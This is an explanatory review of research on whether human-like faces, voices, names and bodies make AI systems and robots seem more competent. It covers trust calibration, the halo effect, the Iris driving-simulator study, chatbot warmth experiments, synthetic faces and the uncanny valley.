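# How human-like faces, voices and bodies affect trust in the competence of AI systems

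## What trust in a machine means and how it is measured

People judge what a machine can do partly from how it looks, sounds and moves. A chatbot can answer in plain text or speak through an animated face, and a robot can have a head and two arms or look like a box on wheels. These features may have nothing to do with ability. For example, adding a smiling face to a language model doesn't make its answers more accurate. Since the 1990s, researchers in psychology, robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems) have tested whether human-like features change how competent a system seems, how much people depend on it and how many of its mistakes they fail to catch. This matters wherever a person is responsible for catching those mistakes, especially if that person hasn't been trained in how the system fails.

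Researchers use the word "trust" for several different things. One experimenter asks people to rate their trust on a five-point scale, while another counts how many people follow a robot in the wrong direction. Some studies seem to conflict only because they measure different things.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems. It defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) points out that when nobody doubts the system's performance, or nobody stands to lose anything, certainty and control replace trust. Someone who rates a photograph of a robot in an online survey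 risks very little, which is a reason to read such ratings with care.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's advice or leaving a task to it. Lee and See put trust and reliance at different points in a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to acts. Other factors can interfere along the way, so an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may have little trust in it but use it anyway because they have even less confidence in working by hand.

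Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's ability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Their examples of overtrust include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours and run aground. Their examples of distrust include paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefit of them. Lee and See also require resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in ability. If an assistant is excellent at grammar and poor at arithmetic, a user who trusts it moderately at everything may have the right amount of trust on average but still be poorly protected from its arithmetic errors.

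*A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust* (Wagner and Nayyar, 2018) analyses trust in terms of risk. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) restates its definition in two parts. A person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the harm that could come from following its recommendation, the chance that the recommendation is faulty, or both. Comparing trust only with the robot's ability leaves out the harm. For example, a woman who lets a chatbot fill in her tax return may know that it gets one return in ten wrong and still overtrust it, because she expects to settle any mistake with a letter to the tax office when she will in fact face a large fine. An experiment in which participants are asked only how reliable the system is would miss her error.

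### Competence and good intentions

A person can trust a system because it seems capable or because it seems to mean well. Lee and See sort the grounds of trust into performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the task) and purpose (why its designers built it). These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, the grounds for trusting people in a widely used model of trust within organisations. Ability applies easily to machines, as Kohn and colleagues note, but integrity and benevolence apply less well, since people may not think a machine has either.

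Some philosophers hold that people can only rely on machines, never trust them, because real trust requires good will from the other party. Lee and See avoid this dispute by defining trust only in terms of whether people expect help with their goals. In practice, people may still see good will in a machine but doubt its competence, or the reverse. A patient might find a care robot kindly but not want it to sort the pills, and an investor might think a trading program very capable but suspect that it serves the broker.

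A friendly face could plausibly raise either belief, and an experimenter who asks only a single question, such as whether people agree with "I trust this system", cannot tell which one changed. The difference matters for oversight, the work of watching a system and correcting it in time. Belief in a system's competence threatens oversight more directly, because a supervisor who thinks the system is competent has less reason to look for mistakes. Experiments are needed to show whether a pleasant impression also raises that belief, which psychologists call a halo effect, since people could like the face without thinking the system more competent.

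### Human-like cues, anthropomorphism and embodiment

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as intentions or understanding, to something that is not human. Engineers also use the word for design features that invite this attribution, which causes confusion because a designer can add a face to a machine and users may still not attribute human traits to it. It is clearer to call such a feature a human-like cue and to keep "anthropomorphism" for the attribution itself.

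Kohn and colleagues list facial features, labels, voice and etiquette among the cues that designers use. Experimenters also vary names, gestures, gaze, movement style and body shape. An avatar is an animated or photorealistic figure on a screen that presents a system's output. A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human body, usually with a head, a torso and two arms. Embodiment means having a physical body in the same space as the user, so a robot vacuum cleaner is embodied despite not looking human, but a lifelike avatar is not. An experiment that compares a talking humanoid in the room with text on a screen changes the body, the voice and the physical presence together, so its result cannot be attributed to any one of them.

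In 2004, Lee and See collected evidence that surface features with no obvious link to a system's capabilities affect trust. In one study they cite, a research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. They advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and to evaluate carefully any attempt to make automation seem like a person, for example by giving it a conversational voice.

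### Asking people and watching them

Researchers have two main ways of finding out how much people trust a system. They can ask, or they can watch what people do. (Some also record physiological signals such as brain activity.)

The best-known questionnaires about robots are the Godspeed scales, which Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) introduced in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots*. Respondents rate their impression of a robot on five-point scales between 24 pairs of opposite words. For the perceived safety pairs, they rate their own state of mind instead.

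| Scale | Number of pairs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 5 | machinelike/humanlike, fake/natural |
| Animacy | 6 | mechanical/organic, dead/alive |
| Likeability | 5 | awful/nice, unfriendly/friendly |
| Perceived intelligence | 5 | foolish/sensible, incompetent/competent, irresponsible/responsible |
| Perceived safety | 3 | agitated/calm, anxious/relaxed |

None of the five scales measures trust. The perceived intelligence scale comes closest to measuring belief in a robot's competence, though its "irresponsible/responsible" item seems to concern character as much as skill. A higher score on that scale shows that people find a robot more intelligent, but not whether they would act on its advice.

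Bartneck and colleagues report that the items within each of the first four scales are acceptably consistent. For perceived intelligence, Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for how closely the answers to a set of items agree, was between 0.75 and 0.77 in three studies, above the customary minimum of 0.7. This is a modest test, because the answers to five questions can agree even if all five measure the wrong thing. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), an entry in George Mason University's catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, gives the series 23% on a checklist of good practice. The steps it lists as missing include a factor analysis, which would test whether the items group into the intended scales, and a test of validity.

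Bartneck and colleagues also warn against treating the scores as absolute values, since the scales are meant for comparing one design with another. This limits their use for measuring calibration, because nobody can compare an average perceived intelligence score of 4.2 with an accuracy of 70% to tell whether the score is too high.

Other questionnaires ask about trust directly. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests of how well people use generative AI, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system. According to the review, however, a high or low trust score cannot by itself show good judgement.

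Researchers measure trust through behaviour in several ways. In studies of advice, participants usually answer a question, see the system's answer and then answer again, and the experimenter counts how often they switch to the system's answer. Recording the first answer separates participants who followed the system from those who already agreed with it. Other studies record whether people go where a robot leads them, as Holbrook and colleagues do in simulated emergencies. In studies of intervention, participants watch an automated process and the experimenter records which failures they catch.

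Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, used people's decisions about whether to check on a robot as a proxy for their trust in it. They asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between a day trip out of telephone contact and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. They checked less as the robot continued to perform well. The researchers acknowledge that habit or inattention might produce the same behaviour.

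People who report more trust in a machine often rely on it only slightly more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants whose questionnaire answers marked them as complacent about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for less complacent participants. Other evidence is mixed. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some work that found a strong relationship between reported and behavioural trust and other work that found large gaps, including a conversational bot study that introduced the term "trust reliance paradox".

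People's stated trust in a machine can differ from their reliance on it, partly because reliance also depends on time, workload, confidence in their own ability and the available alternatives. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little faith in AI's accuracy but used it heavily, one of them because nothing else was available at two in the morning. On the effect of workload, Lee and See report that people caught almost all failures when monitoring the automation was their only task, but did worse when they had other duties. Questionnaire answers may also be inaccurate, since respondents have to recall the experience and may give the answer that seems socially acceptable.

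Behaviour is a better guide to missed errors than a trust score, but simply counting how often people accept advice has the same defect as the score, because it does not separate good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Their search, which ran to December 2025, found 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured this kind of reliance objectively.

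### What a friendly face does to a score

Suppose an AI adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. A user sees each answer and either accepts it or gives the opposite one. With a plain interface, the user accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The user therefore accepts 48 right answers and overturns 28 wrong ones, ending with 76 correct. The designer then adds a friendly face and changes nothing else. The user now trusts the adviser more, accepting 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, but ends with only 73 correct (57 accepted and 16 overturned).

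Suppose instead that the adviser is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the user behaves as before. The score is 72 plus 7, or 79, with the plain interface and 85.5 plus 4, or 89.5, with the face. The same rise in trust now adds 10.5 correct answers.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying how people tell a signal from noise, gives a way to describe what the face did. Each piece of advice leaves the user with a stronger or weaker impression that it is right. Right answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap. The user sets a threshold and accepts whatever comes above it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory in this way. They call the share of correct advice that people follow the hit rate (H) and the share of incorrect advice that people follow the false-alarm rate (F). Two numbers then summarise the user:

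$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here z turns a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the user tells right advice from wrong. The threshold, c, measures how readily the user accepts advice, whatever its quality, and is negative for someone who accepts easily.

| | Plain interface | Friendly face |
|---|---|---|
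| Right answers accepted (H) | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 30% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.16 | −0.95 |
| Correct, adviser right in 60 of 100 | 76 | 73 |
| Correct, adviser right in 90 of 100 | 79 | 89.5 |

Sensitivity stays near 1.4, so the face has only made the user more willing to accept answers, without changing how well they tell right ones from wrong ones. With the face, the user accepts 15 more of every hundred right answers and 30 more of every hundred wrong ones. These effects cancel when the adviser is right two times in three, so the face helps if the adviser is more reliable than that and does harm if it is less reliable.

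That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. With the 90% adviser, the face leads the user to accept 13.5 more right answers, but it also doubles the number of wrong answers accepted, from three to six. If accepting a wrong answer does more than four and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the face leaves the user worse off even with an adviser this accurate. That could easily be true for someone supervising a dangerous process. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, accordingly describes over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes". The half of Wagner and Nayyar's definition that concerns harm is therefore relevant here too.

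Real users often rely on AI advice too little. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews, with advice given as labels or probabilities. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgement and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Applying the formulas to those pooled rates gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which describes people who are poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. In the hotel-review task, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Berger and colleagues' model indicates that simply taking more advice would have raised the score considerably, so a face that made those users more trusting might have helped them.

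Whether more trust is harmful therefore depends on how reliable the system is and how much harm its errors do. Finding that people trust a system more when it has a face is not enough to show overtrust. Experimenters also have to report how often the system was right and give separate counts of the good and bad advice that people accepted.

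## How a human-like appearance becomes a belief about ability

When people think a system is more capable because it has a face, their belief rests on qualities they have attributed to it. Researchers have proposed that this happens in four steps. A person notices a human-like cue, then attributes to the machine either a mind that can think and plan or a pleasant character. The person infers from this that the machine is good at its job, and so relies on it more. For example, a hospital visitor sees a reception robot tilt its head while she speaks. She thinks it is listening, or simply finds it charming, so she concludes that it has understood her question and follows its directions without checking the sign on the wall.

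People may judge a human-like machine to be competent because it seems to have a mind or because it seems to have a pleasant character, and these explanations lead to different predictions. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) gives the example of a robot built to kill. If people infer ability from a mind, the robot should seem more lethal when it appears to think and plan, however much they dislike it. It should seem less lethal when it appears sinister if they instead infer ability from a pleasant character.

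There is good evidence that human-like cues lead people to attribute human traits to AI systems. The evidence that attributing these traits makes people judge the systems as more capable is mixed. There is even less evidence that this judgement makes people rely on the systems more, because many experiments use only a questionnaire and don't measure reliance.

Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, argue that a human-like design probably has much of its effect through what people attribute to the robot, and that the robot's later behaviour strengthens or weakens those attributions. The same cue can lead to different attributions. When a robot with eyes backs away from someone, that person may think it is frightened or polite. An engineer may realise that the eyes play no part in the robot's vision and attribute nothing to it.

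### Why people see minds in machines

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo published the best-known theory of anthropomorphism in 2007. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026) lists the theory's three causes by their technical names. "Elicited agent knowledge" is what people already know about human beings, which a human-like appearance or way of speaking brings to mind. "Effectance motivation" is the wish to understand, predict and control events, which leads people to attribute puzzling behaviour to intentions. "Sociality motivation" is the wish for company, which is stronger in people who lack it.

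Adding a face mainly affects the first cause. The other two depend on the user and the situation, so a lonely or confused user may believe that a plain text box has a mind, while someone who knows how the software works may not believe this even of a lifelike avatar. This is one reason to expect the effect of a face to vary between studies.

There is experimental evidence that people anthropomorphise things partly from a wish to understand them. In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) gave people descriptions of gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably. People anthropomorphised the unpredictable gadgets more, according to the review *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*. The review also cites evidence that a thing seems more predictable to people once they attribute human traits to it. This could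 cause problems for oversight, because a supervisor who watches a system behave erratically may decide that it "got confused" or "wanted to finish early", and then feel able to predict it without having learned anything about how it fails.

### Computers as social actors

The Stanford communication researchers Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves proposed that people apply social rules to computers automatically, without needing to attribute a mind to them, because for most of human history anything that behaved socially was alive. Someone can be polite to a computer while knowing that it has no feelings. Researchers call this idea "computers are social actors", or CASA. If it is right, a human-like cue could lead people to defer to a machine without first attributing a mind to it.

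In early experiments, people seemed to respond to computers as they would to other people. *Talking body* recounts that people preferred computers that flattered them, and judged a computer more favourably when the experimenter labelled it a teammate. The best-known experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, tested them on 12 questions and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Students who rated its performance on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, while those who used an identical machine in the next room gave it 4.5, as if the first group were sparing the computer's feelings. Each group had only ten students.

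Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. Both groups averaged 5.7. Equal averages in a sample of that size make a large effect very unlikely, though a small one of up to about 0.3 standard deviations is still possible. Heyselaar suggests that people treat technology socially only while it is new. If so, chatbots and robots will lose the effect too.

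The experiment did not test that explanation. The original result may instead have been a fluke of a small sample. Heyselaar also notes that people today may assume computers share data, and so may have been polite on both machines.

Even the original result is weak evidence about belief in ability. The experimenters combined 21 ratings into one score, mixing "competent" and "knowledgeable" with "friendly" and "warm", so the students may have been generous only in rating the computer's friendliness and warmth. The experimenters had also removed pictures, voices and the word "I" from the program. The failed replication therefore counts against the claim that people treat every computer socially, but it doesn't show how they respond to a talking face.

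Researchers disagree about whether people will apply social rules to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) cites Heyselaar's result but still expects people to apply them to language models, which are newer and give richer social cues. Others have proposed that people who often use such systems will develop separate habits for dealing with machines, as *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated most of a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human style and found generally smaller effects, which is some sign of change over time.

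### The halo effect

If a pleasant character makes a machine seem competent, the likely reason is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait raises judgements of unrelated traits. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after studying how military officers rated their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives his main figures. When one officer rated 137 aviation cadets, his ratings for intelligence had a correlation of 0.51 with his ratings for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) When eight officers rated the cadets, their ratings for general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with those for flying, a very specialised skill. Thorndike took such figures as a sign that the officers were rating their overall opinion of each man instead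 of his separate traits.

Correlations between ratings can't prove a halo effect, because good qualities may really go together. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, therefore ran an experiment. They showed 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology teacher who spoke English with an accent. In one version he acted warm and said he enjoyed class discussion. In the other he acted cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Students' average liking for him on an eight-point scale was 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one.

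The students also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and about half liked his accent. Most of those who saw the cold version found all three irritating. To check that he hadn't just smiled more when playing the warm teacher, Nisbett and Wilson showed both interviews without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each.

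Hardly any of the students noticed the influence. Most of those who answered a question about it denied that liking the teacher had affected their other ratings. Students who had seen the cold version tended to believe that his looks, manner and accent had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had lowered their ratings of those traits. If people judge machines the same way, asking supervisors whether a friendly avatar has swayed them will reveal very little.

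Nisbett and Wilson distinguish two effects that people call a halo. In the first, someone who knows only that a person is pleasant assumes that the person's unknown qualities are good too. In the second, a good impression changes someone's judgement of a quality even though they can see the evidence needed to judge it. Both could affect users of AI. A person who meets an avatar for the first time has to guess at its ability. A supervisor who has its answers on the screen could judge them directly, so a halo would lead the supervisor to miss an error only if it distorted that judgement.

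The experiment with the warm and cold teacher shows distortion only in judgements of looks and manner, since nobody rated how well he knew psychology. Two other experiments measured judgements closer to ability. Nisbett and Wilson describe one by Landy and Sigall (1974), in which male students gave an essay higher marks if they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who had heard that a lecturer was warm judged him a more effective teacher than those who had heard he was cold. That result is harder to interpret, because warmth may be part of teaching well.

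Measuring a halo is also difficult. *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, a critical review of research on workplace ratings, found no agreed definition of halo and found that common measures of it were unrelated to the accuracy of the ratings. So if a supervisor's ratings of an AI system's different qualities rise and fall together, they may still be accurate.

### A self-driving car called Iris

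Waytz and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people think a machine is more capable when it seems to have a mind. They reasoned that people trust a thoughtful doctor more than a thoughtless one, so a car that seems able to think should also seem better at driving. They put 100 people in a driving simulator and randomly assigned each to one of three cars. The first was an ordinary car that participants drove themselves. The second could control its own steering and speed, and the experimenter explained its features from a script. The third drove in the same way but had a name (Iris), a gender (female) and a recorded human voice, which delivered almost the same script. Participants with the second and third cars therefore received much the same information, but one group heard it from the experimenter and the other seemed to hear it from the car.

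Participants drove two courses of about six minutes each. After the first, they answered three sets of questions:

- Four questions measured anthropomorphism: how smart the car was, and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was about to happen and plan a route.
- Four measured liking, including how enjoyable the drive was and whether participants would want to own such a car.
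- Eight measured trust, including how safe they would feel in such a car and how willing they were to give up control to it.

Near the end of the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers had made the crash almost impossible to avoid, and only one person, in the ordinary car, escaped it. They recorded how much each participant's heart rate rose in the 20 seconds after the collision, and 42 students watched videos of the participants and rated how startled they looked. Waytz and colleagues treated calmness as a behavioural measure of trust because they reasoned that people who trust a car stay more relaxed. Finally, participants said how much they blamed the car and its makers.

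| Average score | Ordinary car | Self-driving | Self-driving, with name, gender and voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism (0–10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust, all measures | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Trust, questionnaire only | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Trust, calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Liking | −0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Blame for the car | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

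The scores for trust, liking and blame are standardised, so zero is roughly the average for all participants.

On the combined measure, people trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.48, p = 0.02). Almost all the evidence for this comes from the crash. The two groups differed clearly in calmness (d = 0.68), but the difference in questionnaire trust could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Heart rate and startle had a correlation of only 0.28. A friendly voice might also soothe people without changing their opinion of the car's driving.

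Participants did not reliably like one self-driving car more than the other (p = 0.55). This is some evidence against a halo effect as the explanation, since a halo effect should start with a more favourable impression. However, the liking questions were about the drive and the car as a product, not about whether Iris seemed pleasant.

Waytz and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable carries the effect of another, and found that anthropomorphism statistically carried the effect of the type of car on overall trust (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.55). This is weaker support for the chain than it appears, for two reasons. First, the analysis coded the three cars as 0, 1 and 2, so it included the difference between driving an ordinary car and being driven, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the rise in anthropomorphism. It therefore doesn't isolate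 the effect of the name, gender and voice. Second, the four anthropomorphism questions are partly about ability. A car that anticipates events and plans routes well is a better self-driving car, so anyone who thought the car did these things had good reason to trust it, whether or not they saw a mind in it.

Participants also blamed Iris less than the nameless car for the crash (d = 0.44). The other driver had caused it, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been as forgiving if Iris had been at fault. The name and voice made no difference to how long people looked away from the road, which is the measure closest to oversight. But both groups looked away less than 3% of the time, so there was little room for a difference to appear in a drive of a few minutes.

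### Warmth, competence and empathy in chatbots

A more recent experiment varied character and ability separately. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people, most of them young, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the chatbot had no face or voice. For 58 participants, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, the instructions varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels or thinks) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) in the same way. Each participant had 18 interactions and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two.

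The table shows how average ratings changed when the researchers raised each quality from minimal to maximal. A dash means no statistically reliable change.

| Quality raised | Rating of that quality | Human-likeness | Competence | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +1.31 | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.53 |
| Competence | +2.97 | – | +2.97 | +2.31 | +3.02 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.31 | +0.37 | +0.80 | +0.50 | +0.87 |
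| Affective empathy | +0.90 | +0.49 | – | – | – |

The warmth figures are a direct test of the halo account. The instructions for warmth and for competence each changed the rating of their own quality by nearly three points. The warmth instructions changed rated warmth by 2.83 points but rated competence by only 0.40, so the halo was small. Competence had a larger effect on warmth, with more competent chatbots rated 0.86 points warmer. Warmth also didn't help incompetent chatbots more than competent ones, unlike attractiveness in the essay experiment, which helped poor work most.

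Competence raised trust by more than two points without making the chatbot seem reliably more human. Affective empathy made it seem more human, and made participants feel closer and more similar to it, but had no detectable effect on trust, usefulness or rated competence. Participants also found the chatbot more human-like when they discussed relationships or healthy living than when they discussed biology or history, but they didn't trust it more. These results are hard to explain if attributing human traits to a chatbot generally leads people to trust its ability.

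The instructions for affective empathy changed ratings of that quality by less than a point, so stronger instructions might have affected trust. The instructions for cognitive empathy barely changed ratings of cognitive empathy, but changed ratings of competence by 0.80. They may have raised trust simply by producing better answers. Differences in content might also explain the warmth results, since an instruction to be friendlier can change what an answer contains.

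The halo effect may also not be this small for every chatbot. Participants encountered versions of very different quality one after another, which probably made the bad ones easy to recognise. In ordinary use, a language model's mistakes are often fluent and look much like its correct answers. Warmth might matter more when people have so little else to judge by, but the experiment didn't test that.

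This experiment and the one with Iris provide little evidence about the last step of the chain. Kadambi and colleagues collected ratings, and the script in the driving simulator suggested when participants should switch on the self-driving features. Since reported trust predicts reliance only loosely, a half-point rise in a trust rating may change very few decisions. In experiments with physical robots, however, people who rated a robot as more intelligent deferred to it more.

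### When people already expect machines to be right

Another possible explanation for small effects of human-like cues is that people expect machines to be almost perfect before they see any face, an expectation that human-factors researchers call the perfect automation schema. On this account, a face adds little to belief in a machine's ability because that belief is already high. People already trust a pocket calculator's sums, for example, so giving it eyes would not make it seem better at them. A human-like cue could even lower expectations by reminding people of human error. ISPR's press article *Cars Are Social Actors* (2014) sums up Waytz's advice to designers as "machine enough to be flawless, mindful enough to be relatable", which treats reliability as a result of seeming like a machine.

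The questionnaire results for the self-driving cars fit this explanation. In standardised scores, trust was 0.78 higher for the nameless self-driving car than for the ordinary car, and only 0.23 higher again for Iris. But these scores can't show whether trust in the nameless car was already near the top of the questionnaire's scale, and people's calmness in the crash did change with the name and voice.

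The chatbot results fit this explanation less well. If high expectations leave no room for warmth to matter, warmth should have added less trust for a highly competent chatbot than for a poor one, but Kadambi and colleagues found no sign of this difference. Berger and colleagues found that people were reluctant to take good advice, which is also hard to reconcile with a general belief that machines are perfect.

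How accurate people expect a system to be probably depends on its task. They may expect near-perfection from a calculator or a route planner but not from a program that diagnoses skin cancer or gives marriage advice. If so, a face could do more to raise belief in the ability of the second kind of system, because expectations start lower. An experimenter could test this by asking people how often they expect a system to be right before showing some of them its face.

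## Faces and avatars on screens

An avatar can speak the same words that a chatbot would show as text, which gives the user a face to judge as well as an answer.

People can form an impression of character from a face in as little as a tenth of a second, according to *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, a Lancaster University press release about experiments on synthetic faces. A user may therefore decide that an avatar looks honest before hearing its advice. A face can also make people feel personally addressed. An on-screen nurse who looks at a patient while explaining hip surgery seems to be speaking to him in particular, unlike a leaflet written for every patient, and he may feel rude questioning what she tells him.

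Expressions also affect trust, because a nod can look like understanding and a steady gaze like confidence. A human doctor who is unsure may hesitate or frown, but an avatar's expression may give no sign of how reliable its answer is. *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (Boumans, Cramer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital avatar in which a language model writes the answers, while a game engine switches the figure between listening and talking and moves its lips in time with the speech. The figure would look just as attentive if the language model had misunderstood the question.

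### How trustworthy synthetic faces look

Designers can now generate photorealistic faces of people who don't exist. In *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) tested how trustworthy such faces look. They generated 400 faces with the image generator StyleGAN2 and used software to find a similar real face for each. 223 people then each rated 128 faces from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy).

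Synthetic faces scored 4.82 on average for trustworthiness and real ones 4.48 (d = 0.49). The difference between women's faces (4.94) and men's (4.36) was larger (d = 0.82), so a designer who wanted a trustworthy-looking avatar might gain more by making it female than by making it synthetic. Nightingale and Farid suggest that synthetic faces score higher because they tend to look more like an average face, which people generally find more trustworthy.

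Most people can't tell that these faces are synthetic. In a companion paper, *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), the same researchers report that 315 people sorted real faces from synthetic ones with 48.2% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. Another 219 people, who learned about the usual flaws in synthetic faces and received feedback after each image, reached only 59.0%.

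*AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, by Alexis McGuire and colleagues including Nightingale and Farid, also tested faces from diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. People rated these faces less realistic than the older synthetic faces but more trustworthy. On the same seven-point scale, real faces averaged 4.03, the older synthetic faces 4.36 and the diffusion faces 4.70, according to Lancaster University. McGuire suggests that people may judge realism and trustworthiness by different psychological processes. If so, making an avatar look a little artificial may not make users more cautious about it.

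The advantage of synthetic faces may also depend on what researchers ask. *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust* examines a questionnaire that shows people faces to measure how much they trust strangers. Scores were roughly the same across five sets of faces, including a synthetic set, except that they were lower for faces chosen to look untrustworthy.

All of these ratings are of photographs of strangers who gave no advice. People who call a stranger's face trustworthy probably mean that the person looks honest or harmless, which has little to do with whether the person knows medicine. The ratings show that a synthetic face can make a good first impression, but not whether the same face would make a chatbot's answers seem more accurate.

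### The uncanny valley

A human-like face can also put people off. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, but that when a robot looks almost human, people find it eerie and like it much less. He thought liking would rise again once the robot was indistinguishable from a person. Mori called the drop the uncanny valley and expected it to be deeper for robots that move. He based the proposal on personal experience and conjecture, without data.

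Maya Mathur and David Reichling tested the idea in 2016 with photographs of 80 real robots, whose faces ranged from completely mechanical to almost indistinguishable from human. People's ratings of how likeable the faces were followed Mori's curve. The researchers also measured trust with a game, according to *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over “Uncanny Valley”*, a summary for general readers in Atlas of Science. Players received some imaginary money and chose how much of it to send to each robot. The experimenter would triple that amount, and the robot would decide how much to give back, so a player who sent $10 would turn it into $30 but might get none of it back. Players expected a real bonus if they did well.

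Players sent less money to robots in the uncanny valley. This drop was smaller than the drop in liking, and it also depended on the robot's facial expression. This is evidence that a face can change decisions as well as ratings. But players were judging whether a robot would be fair, and someone who refused to send money to an eerie android might still trust its competence at a task such as arithmetic.

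In a larger follow-up, *Uncanny but not confusing* (2020), Mathur, Reichling and colleagues showed 122 robot faces and 60 human faces, all with neutral expressions, to 358 people at six universities and colleges. Participants used scales from −100 to 100 to rate how human-like each face looked and how pleasant or creepy it would be to deal with that robot or person, for instance when asking a question at a museum's information desk.

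| Point on the fitted curve | Human-likeness | Likeability |
|---|---|---|
| First peak | −80.9 | −18.0 |
| Bottom of the valley | −23.6 | −67.4 |
| Final peak | 93.2 | 59.6 |

The valley was deep but not where Mori had placed it, because the most disliked faces still looked more mechanical than human. Even the best-liked mechanical faces were slightly unpleasant on average. The results also count against a popular explanation that people dislike these faces because they can't tell whether they are looking at a robot or a person. Participants disagreed most about which they were seeing when a face's human-likeness was about 42, but they liked those faces much more than the ones at the bottom of the valley. Mathur and colleagues think a mismatch between features, such as mechanical eyes in a human-like face, is a more promising explanation.

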